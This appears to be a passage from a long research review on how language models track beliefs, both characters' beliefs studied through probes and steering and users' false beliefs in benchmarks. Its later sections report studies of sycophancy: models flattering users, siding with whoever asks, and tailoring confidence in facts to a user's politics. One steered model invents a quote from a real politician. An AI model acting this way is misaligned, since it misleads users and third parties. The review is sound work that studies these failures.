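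The early evidence came from probes. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B stories, each followed by a statement. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, then a coworker replaces it with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The statement might be "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". Each probe used the output of a single attention head to predict either whether the statement was true or whether Noor believed it. Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Most carried none about Noor's belief, but probes on a small group of heads in the middle layers predicted it correctly more than 80% of the time.

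Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads towards "the character believes this, and it is false". Mistral's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on false-belief questions but fell from 95% to 85% on true-belief questions. Steering in random directions had almost no effect. In DeepSeek-7B, steering raised false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories in which the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. So steering seems to have changed which answer DeepSeek favoured without making it better at telling the two situations apart.

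### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model gets from the story to the answer. They mainly used Llama-3-70B and stories in which two people each fill a container. Suppose Bob fills a jar with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. To say what Carla believes the cup contains, the model has to find the drink that goes with both Carla and the cup. It does this a bit like a cloakroom, which attaches one half of a ticket to the coat and gives the other half to the owner:

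1. The model labels the characters, objects and drinks by order of appearance. Carla is the second character, and coffee is the second drink. Prakash and colleagues call these labels ordering IDs.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the labels for Carla and the cup (the *address*) together with the label "second drink" (the *payload*).
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the end of the question (the *pointer*). Attention heads there look back for the matching address and retrieve "second drink".
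4. Another lookback uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee".

The best evidence for the lookback account is an error that Prakash and colleagues induced in the model. They ran the model on another story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and copied the last token's activations into the run on the original story. When they copied from a layer after the 56th, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word by then. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The lookback account predicts this error because the activations at that stage contain only the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is Bob's beer.

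When the story adds that Carla can see what Bob is doing, the model appears to use a third lookback. It gives the sentence about who can see whom a label, and later uses that label to add Bob's actions to what Carla knows. Prakash and colleagues are less sure what information this lookback retrieves, because the possibilities can't be told apart in a story with only two characters. They found the same general mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. They only used stories that the model answered correctly, so the results don't show what happens when it fails.

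### A slot for the value and a router for the question

In the story about Bob and Carla, each container holds one drink, and the only question is who knows about it. Anna's cup is a harder case, because she believes it is one colour when it is actually another. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) had models read both colours, in random order, and then complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

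Steele and colleagues searched the model's activations for a small set of directions that control its answer. For instance, if copying only the part of the activations along those directions from a text about a red cup into a text about a blue one changes the answer from "blue" to "red", then that part holds the colour. They call it the *value slot*.

The slot found using questions about what Anna believes controlled the answers about reality almost as well, though one might expect a separate slot for each. Its effect carried over at 95% of full strength in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B, compared with about 3% for random directions. So the slot holds a colour without marking it as believed or real.

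The model distinguishes belief from reality when it processes the question. Suppose a text says that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. Models usually complete the sentence "The cup is" with "red". Steele and colleagues took a small part of the activations from a text about somebody's belief that a different object was, say, green, and copied it into the end of this sentence. The model then answered "blue" every time. If the copied part had contained a colour, the answer would have been "green", so the part apparently meant something like "answer with the belief". The reverse also worked every time. When the copied part came from a text about reality, the model answered a question about Anna's belief with the true colour.

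Steele and colleagues call this part the *router*. Belief and reality have separate routers, and each produced at most 28% of the other's effect. Because a search like this can find directions that change the answer when overwritten but that the model doesn't otherwise use, the researchers also deleted the routers from ordinary runs. In OLMo-2, deleting the belief router cut accuracy on the belief question from 96% to 0%, and deleting the reality router cut accuracy on the reality question from 100% to 2%. Deleting random directions made almost no difference.

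In one of the Qwen models, a probe on the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the clause about belief or the one about reality. The information was present at that word, but the slot that controlled the answer there treated both colours alike, so probes alone could not have settled the question.

If the same holds for Measure 4, a system could store the voter's belief correctly but select the wrong value and answer with the facts. It would then appear not to know her opinion. The tendency to complete "The cup is" with the real colour makes this more plausible, since a system might give its own view when a question doesn't clearly ask for hers.

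### Stated and inferred beliefs

A belief can reach the slot in two ways. The text may state it, or the model may have to work it out from what somebody saw. For example, if Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna painting, Carol should think the cup is blue.

Steele and colleagues found that stated and inferred beliefs mostly share a slot. In models without post-training, the slot they found using one kind of belief controlled the other kind at 74% to 97% of full strength. In the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, the slot found using inferred beliefs controlled stated ones at 89%, but the slot found using stated beliefs controlled inferred ones at only 47%. Post-training may add something to how the model represents inferred beliefs that is missing for stated ones, although the post-trained OLMo-2 did not show this difference.

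Only the inferred beliefs depend on who saw what. When the researchers changed the story so that Carol saw Ben instead of Anna, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 99% of the time. When the text stated a belief outright, adding a sentence about what the person had seen never changed Qwen's answer and changed Mistral's 5% of the time. Steele and colleagues think the models infer beliefs through the visibility lookback that Prakash and colleagues described, but they have not located the components responsible.

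They also tested what happens when the two kinds of evidence conflict, using GPT-4o mini, whose activations they could not see. The text first stated a character's belief about an object's colour, and then somebody repainted the object. The model reported the new colour 91% of the time when the character saw the repainting, and kept the stated colour 84% of the time when she didn't. Both answers are correct. A system describing a voter would need the same ability, because people say what they think and then read something that changes their minds.

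The ability to infer what Carol thinks appears somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Steele and colleagues tested three models of around 3 billion parameters, which all failed, and three of 7 billion, which all passed. One of the smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B, was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which painter came last, so it was often repeating the last colour. After four worked examples in the prompt, the order stopped mattering, which suggests that the model could do the task but needed help to show it. Worked examples did not help it with Anna's cup, so it seems to lack the ability to keep a believed colour separate from the real one.

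Steele and colleagues have preliminary results on second-order beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The post-trained Qwen2.5-7B used the same slot for these as for first-order beliefs, while Qwen2.5-14B had a separate router for them. Each result comes from a single model, but together they suggest that these models don't need a new kind of storage for each extra layer of belief, only another way to select from the existing storage.

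### Is any of this specific to minds?

The sentence about Anna's belief resembles many that are not about minds, such as sentences saying that a cup is blue in a painting, was blue yesterday, or would be blue if things were different. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, therefore found a router using one kind of sentence and tested it on the others. A score of 0 meant that the router did no better than random directions, and 1 meant that it did as well as a router found using the kind of sentence being tested. The average score was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B, and belief did not stand out from the other kinds of sentence.

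Steele and colleagues had set 0.7 in advance as the minimum for a shared mechanism, and two of the three models only just reached it. The models were also about the same size as those that struggled to keep Anna's belief apart from reality in their answers. A larger model might separate beliefs more sharply from paintings.

Sahin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method and a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. They used tasks about false beliefs, out-of-date photographs and short Python programs. In Python, `b = a.copy()` creates a separate copy of the list `a`, so `b` keeps the old values when `a` changes. With `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too. In all three tasks, the model has to give the old value if the belief, photograph or copy no longer matches the current state.

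The researchers patched each of the model's 1,920 attention heads in turn, using pairs of texts that differed in whether there was a mismatch, in the correct answer, or in both. Heads that detected a mismatch were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and heads that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. When both the mismatch and the answer changed, the sum of their separate effects predicted the result with a correlation of 0.98. Removing the mismatch signal from false-belief stories made the later heads attend more to the object's current location than to its old one.

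Much the same heads detected mismatches in all three tasks. The correlations between their effects were:

| Tasks compared | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Beliefs and Python | 0.90 |
| Photographs and Python | 0.85 |
| Beliefs and photographs | 0.76 |

The same heads could carry a different signal in each task and still produce a correlation, so Sahin and colleagues also steered the model. For each task, they calculated how the activations of 22 mismatch-detecting heads differed between cases with and without a mismatch, then added that difference to the heads' activations while the model processed belief stories. They measured the effect in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words. A lead of 20 logits makes one word almost 500 million times as probable as another. The signal from photographs shifted the model towards the other answer by 23.2 logits, the signal from beliefs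 by 20.9, and the signal from Python by 15.6.

A signal taken from stories about photographs changed answers about beliefs at least as much as one taken from beliefs. But on questions about Python, the signals from beliefs and photographs had less than 40% of the effect of Python's own signal.

Sahin and colleagues found no attention heads that respond to beliefs alone, which counts against the idea that models pass false-belief tests with a faculty used only for reasoning about minds. Evidence suggests that people do have such a faculty. A brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs, and many autistic children pass false-photograph tests but fail false-belief tests. Sahin and colleagues caution that they may have missed heads specific to beliefs, and that their stories are regular enough for a model to solve with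 an abstract template.

A general mechanism is not necessarily worse at reporting beliefs, but its reliability probably depends on how closely a belief resembles an out-of-date record. Sally's belief about her marble was once true, so the model can go back to an earlier state of the world to find it. The voter's belief about Measure 4 was never true, so the model has to rely on what the text says she believes, as it does for Anna, whose cup may never have been blue.

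### Belief heads

In these experiments, as in the Sally-Anne story, the text supplies both the truth and the belief. One study, *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), looks at facts that a model already knows from its training. It describes an AI system, also called Mechanist, that plans and carries out experiments on other models. In one project, the system gave models prompts in which a person's belief conflicted with common knowledge. A model might read that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles, and then be asked either where James thinks it is held or where it is actually held, which is New Jersey.

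In Pythia-1B, a small open model, Mechanist identified one attention head that mattered for questions about James's belief and three others that mattered for questions about the facts. Ablating them had opposite effects:

| Heads removed | Correct about the belief | Correct about the fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86% | 78% |
| The belief head | 34% | 71% |
| The three fact heads | 100% | 21% |

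The model's general ability to predict text barely changed, and removing randomly chosen heads had little effect on either question. Wang and colleagues compare the two failures to egocentric and altercentric interference.

A simpler explanation may be that the model copies the place named in the prompt, which mentions Los Angeles but never New Jersey. A model that did this would be right about James's belief and wrong about the final's location, which is how Pythia-1B behaves without its three fact heads. The "belief head" might be a head for copying names, and the other three might keep the model from copying when it shouldn't. Steele and colleagues ruled out this kind of copying by putting both colours in the text. Pythia-1B's training also fits the simpler explanation, since the model was already good at reporting beliefs after 2,000 steps, while its ability to state the fact despite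 a contrary belief developed more slowly.

Mechanist improved the models' answers by strengthening these heads, although exactly what the heads do is uncertain. It trained a probe to recognise the kind of question and strengthened the matching heads. On facts it had not used before, overall accuracy rose by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. Prompting the models with the kind of answer to give raised accuracy by at most 3.1 points. The steering turned only about 1% of right answers into wrong ones. But the benefit shrank as the models grew, and in Pythia-2.8B about 25 heads shared the role of the three fact heads, so the method may have little to offer for large models.

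Mechanist also questioned three commercial models, without access to their activations:

| Model | Correct about the fact | Correct about the belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.6% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 69% |

The questions were multiple-choice stress tests about facts that the models reliably knew, so these scores are not comparable with Pythia's and are weak evidence about everyday use. Newer models have also replaced all three. Still, the errors were strikingly one-sided. James's belief almost never affected the models' answers about the facts, but the models often failed to report the belief, which is the more worrying error for a mediator.

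### From coloured cups to political beliefs

The most detailed findings come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, though Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks in much larger ones. The experiments also concern a model's next word, whereas the best current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If such a model writes, "She has only read the leaflet, so she thinks the tax will go up," it has stated the belief it inferred and can look it up when it answers. This may partly explain why reasoning helps so much on theory-of-mind tests. It also means that the internal process of inferring a person's belief from what they have seen could matter less in practice than these experiments suggest.

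A correct report also doesn't guarantee that the model uses the belief correctly. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a colour and a sorting rule: blue and green things go to Anna, red and brown things to Ben. One set of directions inside the model changed the colour it reported every time but never changed who got the object. Another set changed who got the object every time, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. In Falcon3-3B, changing the reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time. The test involved no conflict between belief and reality, but a similar separation could explain why models sometimes state a character's belief correctly and then ignore it when predicting what the character will do.

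Researchers have also found a different kind of information in activations, about politics. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one tweet from each party, it separates the two correctly about 94% of the time. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) showed that changing the output of attention heads can shift the political leaning of models' answers in several languages.

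Tam's steering results show that this is far from representing what somebody believes. When Tam steered the model to the right, it continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the claim to Mo Brooks, a real Republican congressman, along with a made-up estimate of the tax increase. When Tam steered it to the left, the model praised the policy in its own voice. The same direction influenced whom the model quoted, what it claimed they had said, and what it asserted itself, which a belief report has to keep separate. The direction captures how each party's politicians tend to write, which may help a model guess what a Republican would say, but it doesn't distinguish Brooks's opinion from the facts about Medicare or from the model's own view.

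Researchers could easily set up a closer test for a question like Measure 4. They could give a model the ballot text and the voter's mistaken opinion, then check whether a router found using coloured cups switches the answer from "leaves income tax alone" to "raises income tax". They could then leave out the ballot text and use a real measure that the model knows from training. The test would not work in the same way for whether the borrowing is wise, because that question has no agreed answer for "in reality" to select.

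## What goes wrong when the believer is the user?

When a system has to report its own user's belief, it can make two opposite errors. It may fail to acknowledge a belief that the user has just stated, because the belief is false, or it may adopt the belief and treat it as fact. Suppose the voter types, "I believe Measure 4 raises income tax," when it doesn't. If she asks whether that's right, the system should tell her that it isn't. If she asks for a summary of her position to send to a neighbour, the system should write that she believes the measure raises income tax.

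These errors are again egocentric and altercentric interference. But unlike Sally in the story about the marble, the user reads the answer, and developers have trained the system both to correct users' mistakes and to give answers that people like.

### Failing to acknowledge a false belief

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, created KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation) to test whether models can tell belief, knowledge and fact apart. They took 50 facts in each of ten subjects from reference works such as Britannica, then altered each fact slightly to make a false counterpart. For example, one true sentence says QR codes were invented in Japan in 1994, and its counterpart says the UK. They put each of these 1,000 sentences into 13 question templates, which produced 13,000 questions. Some templates ask whether a sentence is true, some ask who believes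 it, and some ask about nested knowledge, such as what follows if James knows that Mary knows something.

One of the simplest templates caused the most trouble: "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" Here p stands for a seed sentence, and the model chooses between "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The right answer is always "yes". GPT-4o gave it 98.2% of the time when p was true, but only 64.4% of the time when p was false. Models did better when the believer was somebody called James:

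| Model | "I believe", p true | "I believe", p false | "James believes", p false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4 | 93.4% | 22.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 69.0% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.0% | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| Average of 15 models | 92.1% | 54.4% | 80.6% |

The published study extended the test to 24 models. Nature Asia's summary of the results, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports that models released before GPT-4o were 38.6% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. For GPT-4o and later models, the figure was 34.3%. When the belief was a third person's, the drop in accuracy for false beliefs shrank from 15.5% to 1.6%, so the newer models improved much more on other people's beliefs than on the user's.

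One of the false sentences is about the Chinese government lending dragons to zoos. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted that a third person believed this, but when the user claimed to believe it, the model answered that nobody could. The model's correction can also be wrong. When a user said they believed that Geoffrey Hinton had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which is true, GPT-4o relied on outdated information and failed to confirm the belief.

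### Did the models misread the question?

"Do I believe that p?" is a strange thing to ask right after saying that you do. A cooperative listener would look for a more sensible question behind it, such as whether the belief is correct. The models' high scores on true sentences don't rule out this reading, because the answer is "yes" either way. A model that only checked the facts would get every true sentence right and every false one wrong.

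Other KaBLE results suggest that wording matters. When Suzgun and colleagues added that Mary does *not* believe p and then asked whether James does, accuracy on false sentences rose by about 12 percentage points, excluding one model that did much worse. They suggest that repeating the word "believe" made the question clearer. Changing the question to "Do I *really* believe that p?" lowered accuracy on false sentences by about 10 points.

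Odd wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because models do much better on the question about James, which is just as repetitive. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, James Zou, who led the study with Mirac Suzgun, gives a more naturally worded example. A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe people use. According to Zou, ChatGPT asks for clarification and explains that the 10% figure is a myth.

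The most informative test is a rerun from August 2026. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave the first-person task to ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, using 18 expressions. With "I believe", the models were 28 points less accurate on false sentences than on true ones. The gap was 49 points with "I am certain" and 50 with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", it reversed, and the models were 14 points more accurate on false sentences. Fact-checking would produce this reversal, because a model that confuses having a doubt with being right to doubt would answer "yes" when the sentence is false.

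Nguyen and Salim then had another model sort 9,000 of the written explanations by their reasoning. About 43% checked whether the sentence was true. When it was false, explanations of this kind led to the right answer only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. To find out whether the checking caused the errors, the researchers added an instruction about it to the prompt. These are the average scores for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain":

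| Added instruction | Sentence true | Sentence false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.2% | 48.3% |
| Fact-check first | 84.4% | 37.2% |
| Fact-check or don't | 87.1% | 56.8% |
| Your job is not fact-checking | 94.5% | 80.7% |

Most of the 32-point gain probably came from telling the models not to check. All three instructions also mention that the question is about the user's stated belief, which might have helped by itself, but the neutral version contains the same words and raised accuracy on false sentences by less than 9 points.

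The models can therefore acknowledge a false belief, but by default they often answer a different question. Newer models are not always better. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, from 2026, confirmed only 33% of false beliefs, while Gemma 3 27B, from 2025, confirmed 97%. When instructed not to fact-check, the Qwen model confirmed 96%. Nobody seems to have published a rerun on the leading commercial models of 2026. The closest is the Mechanist study's stress test, in which GPT-5.4 and two other commercial models often failed to report a third person's false belief. The problem may therefore not be limited to users' beliefs.

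Suzgun and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from post-training, because the example conversations emphasise factual accuracy more than acknowledging beliefs. This is plausible but untested. Nguyen and Salim showed that fact-checking causes errors, but they did not show where the fact-checking comes from. Giving the same models the task before and after post-training would be a fairly easy way to test the explanation.

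Another possibility is that models know the link between stating and believing only as a rule about sentences. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence can be true, but it sounds absurd because people who assert something imply that they believe it. The models mostly recognised the absurdity, but their written reasoning suggests that they recalled a rule about this well-known paradox and did not work out what the speaker must believe. Such a model could know that people believe what they sincerely say and still fail to apply this to its user.

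Few people ask a chatbot whether they believe what they have just said. The error matters more when a user needs the system to track their views, such as when taking notes or preparing a statement for the other side of a dispute. A system can do this and still correct the user, for example by saying, "You believe that Measure 4 raises income tax, but it doesn't."

### Sycophancy and preference training

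Sycophancy, the opposite error, is better known. Agreement alone does not prove it, since the user may be right. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions for it in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. The user must give some cue about what they believe or want to hear, the model's answer must move towards it, and the move must make the answer less sound, for instance by leaving out a correction. The third condition would not be met if the system changed its answer because the voter showed it a clause in the ballot text that it had overlooked, or if it only expressed sympathy with her worries about money.

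The usual explanation for sycophancy is training on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree with users, even when they are wrong.

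Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) found less support for the first step than this explanation suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they examined three public collections of such comparisons and used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user. Most often, the two answers agreed with the user equally. When they differed, people more often preferred the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6 percentage points of all comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The margin was often largest when the user was right, when agreeing is not sycophantic.

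There were exceptions. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, the margin was 23.4 points for moral or interpersonal claims that the grader marked invalid. In Community Alignment, it was slightly negative for the same kind of claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these collections, so they can't rule out that training turns a weak preference into a strong tendency.

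The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using a language model as the judge in place of people. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write grading criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the judge favoured the opposite values. When the researchers picked values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. So well-meant criteria can train a model to agree too much, but the effect in this experiment was small.

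Information about the user had a larger effect and required no further training. The researchers put a one-paragraph description of the user before the question, as chatbots with memory often do. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of someone else had little effect, so the models were apparently responding to who the user was.

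### Deferring to sources other than the user

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that researchers have put too much emphasis on the user's approval. Models change their answers in response to many kinds of information in a conversation, which Shapira and colleagues call *in-context updating*. This is usually good, since a model should revise its answer when it reads a correction in a reliable source. On their account, a model is sycophantic about facts when it gives too much weight to a user's unsupported claim.

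One study tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on multiple-choice questions they had answered correctly, adding to each question a sentence that endorsed a plausible wrong answer. The endorsement came from the user ("I believe the answer is B"), a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool. The models followed the user more often than the friend, but they followed the more credible sources much more often than either. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

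In another version, the prompt described an independent source as being right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the source's answer more often when this figure was higher. They evidently responded to how good the evidence looked, even though they gave too much weight to a bare "I believe".

Shapira and colleagues also varied the audience, telling the model either that the user would see its answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's wrong claim swayed the models about as much in both cases. The models hadn't overlooked the instructions. When tested, they could state who would see the answer, and they used this information in a side task where it affected how many points they earned.

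This result counts against the idea that models privately reject the user's claim and agree only to please the person reading. It is weaker evidence about how the tendency to agree arose. If training on people's approval had taught a model to trust users too much, it could easily keep doing so when no user is reading. Such training might also explain why the models trusted an unsupported claim more when it came from the user than from the user's friend.

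A further comparison included questions that the models had initially got wrong, with the added sentence now endorsing the *right* answer. These made up half of the total, so the figures below cover both helpful and harmful changes of mind:

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

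Opus 5 would rank far ahead on a test that measured only the first column, but the second column shows that it also rarely changed its answer for an expert or a textbook, including when it should have. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly everything from credible sources and most of what users claimed. Neither pattern suits a mediator, which has to resist a voter's mistake about Measure 4 but accept a correction from the budget office.

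Opus 5 might have been more confident in its original answers, so Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with itself before and after adding instructions against sycophancy. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they made the models less willing to follow credible sources as well as users. In the commercial models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87.

### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

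To find out whether sycophancy and useful updating depend on the same parts of a model, Shapira and colleagues removed some of the weights, or parameters, from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, they collected 512 examples in which it had given in to a user. They then gave every weight w a score,

S(w) = average of (−w × ∂ℓ/∂w),

where ℓ is the *loss*, which is high when the model finds an answer improbable, and ∂ℓ/∂w is how quickly the loss rises as w increases. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −w, so the score estimates how much less probable the sycophantic answers would become without that weight. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and ordinary instructions. Of the remaining ones, they set the 1,000 with the highest scores to zero, or about one in ten million.

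The models became less sycophantic, including on new questions and with new wordings, and their scores on general tests hardly changed. But they also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, even when these would have corrected a mistake. The researchers had not used any examples with such sources to choose the weights. When they repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with different random samples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so sycophancy and deference to credible sources seem to share a substantial part of their mechanism, but not all of it.

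In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues identified one direction in a model's activations for agreeing with a user's false claim and another for agreeing with a true one. They could strengthen or weaken either kind of agreement with little effect on the other. They also found a separate direction for praising the user. Shapira and colleagues likewise found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with excessive praise or moral validation.

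The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because Vennemeyer and colleagues used facts that the models already knew, so agreeing with a true claim didn't require a model to revise a belief. It is harder when the model is wrong and someone else is right. An internal signal that a claim contradicts the model's own answer could help it avoid agreeing with a mistaken user, but the same signal would appear when the model reads a textbook that correctly contradicts it. To tell good updates from bad ones, the model would also have to use evidence about the source.

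### Taking the side of whoever asks

In a personal or political dispute, many of a user's claims are about people who aren't there to respond. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a benchmark for whether models protect a user's self-image when they should challenge it. It draws partly on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. When the top comment blamed the poster, eight models still sided with the poster 42% of the time on average. For example, GPT-4o told a user who had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins that their intention to clean up was "commendable".

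The top comment on a forum is not a very good standard of right and wrong. A later version of the study added a measure that relies less on such comments. It presented the same conflict twice, once from each party's point of view, and the 11 models tested sided with both narrators in 48% of the conflicts.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated this with newer models and 1,000 pairs of posts. They tested each model both through its consumer app and through its API, the interface that programmers and most researchers use. The figures show how often the model cleared both parties:

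| Model | Through the API | In the consumer app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models did this about twice as often in the app as through the API. Klem and Peters suggest that app developers may instruct the models to be warm and supportive, but their study can't identify the cause. DeepSeek's large difference in the opposite direction is also hard to explain. Since most studies of sycophancy use APIs, they may understate how much sycophancy ordinary users encounter.

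Clearing both parties isn't always inconsistent. The models had to give a one-word verdict, and sometimes nobody is at fault. The two narrators may also give different information. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a bar without making dinner, while the mother describes a "much-needed night" with coworkers. But these objections apply equally to the app and the API, so they don't explain the difference between them. Klem and Peters turned reasoning off or kept it low where they could. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, sided with both narrators less often.

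One-word verdicts leave out how a mediator describes the absent person, which is what it most needs to get right. In another of Klem and Peters's examples, a user asked whether it was wrong to dislike a friend's closeness to the user's ex-boyfriend. DeepSeek answered that there was an unspoken code between friends and that this friend was breaking it. The friend might not accept that any such code exists. DeepSeek had only the user's side, but it presented the user's view of the friend as fact.

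Klem and Peters used GPT-4o to grade answers from the consumer apps, and it marked between 59% and 93% of them as accepting the user's framing without challenge. Those rates are probably too high. On a sample where two human annotators agreed, they marked 30% of answers this way, while GPT-4o marked 52%.

A model can also contradict what a user believes and still be sycophantic. Cheng (2025) gives the example of a user who says, "I think I did something wrong." The model replies that they did nothing wrong and that their actions make sense. It rejects the user's stated belief to support the one they would presumably prefer. A test that measures sycophancy only by agreement with stated beliefs would count this reply as independent.

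*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports experiments with 2,405 people. In some, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Sycophantic answers weakened people's intentions to act for the benefit of others and made them more dependent on the AI.

### Telling each side different facts

A chatbot can adjust to an opinion that the user never states. *AI Pandering* (2026) audited ChatGPT and Grok by having language models play users with various political outlooks who never stated their ideology. These simulated users talked with the chatbots about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. In 60–90% of the conversations, the chatbot moved towards the user's initial view. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different users, and expressed different degrees of confidence in identical facts. The effect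 appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views. Some answers encouraged users to act on their views in the real world.

Moving towards a user's view can be reasonable if the user has given good arguments for it. The different levels of confidence in identical facts are harder to defend, since the safety of a vaccine doesn't depend on the politics of the person asking. Simulated users may express their views more consistently than real ones do, so the rates may not apply to everyday conversations. Still, the result fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that a description of the user increases inappropriate agreement.

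The chatbot may well have been right about what the user believed in these conversations. It apparently inferred this from hints, as a good mediator would, but then let it affect what it presented as fact. A mediator who did the same in separate conversations might tell the voter that Measure 4 could well raise income tax and tell her neighbour that it certainly won't. They would then disagree more than before, and each could cite the mediator as a source.

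### Why a cure for one error can worsen the other

The sentence "I believe Measure 4 raises income tax" is weak evidence about the measure but strong evidence about the voter. Bayes' rule shows how different the two can be. It multiplies the odds of a claim by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(sentence | claim true) / P(sentence | claim false).

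Suppose the system has read the ballot text and gives a probability of 1% that the measure raises income tax. The user then says that it does. If voters are twice as likely to say this about a measure that raises income tax as about one that doesn't, the probability should rise to about 2%. The system should also update its probability that the user *believes* the measure raises income tax. If 30% of voters believe this, and those who do are 90 times as likely to say so as those who don't, that probability should rise from 30% to about 97%.

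So the system should give her sentence almost no weight when judging whether the claim is true, and a great deal when judging whether she believes it. Training it to give less weight to whatever users say might reduce sycophancy but also make it less willing to accept what they say about their own beliefs. Training it to accept more of what they say could have the reverse effect. Shapira and colleagues showed that measures against sycophancy can also affect how a system treats textbooks. Nobody seems to have tested whether these measures also lower scores on KaBLE's first-person questions.

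The instruction that worked well for Nguyen and Salim has a similar risk. A system told that its job is not fact-checking might describe the voter's position correctly but leave her mistake uncorrected when she asks about the tax. Nguyen and Salim warn that people could use the instruction to suppress legitimate corrections, but they did not measure its effect on factual questions.

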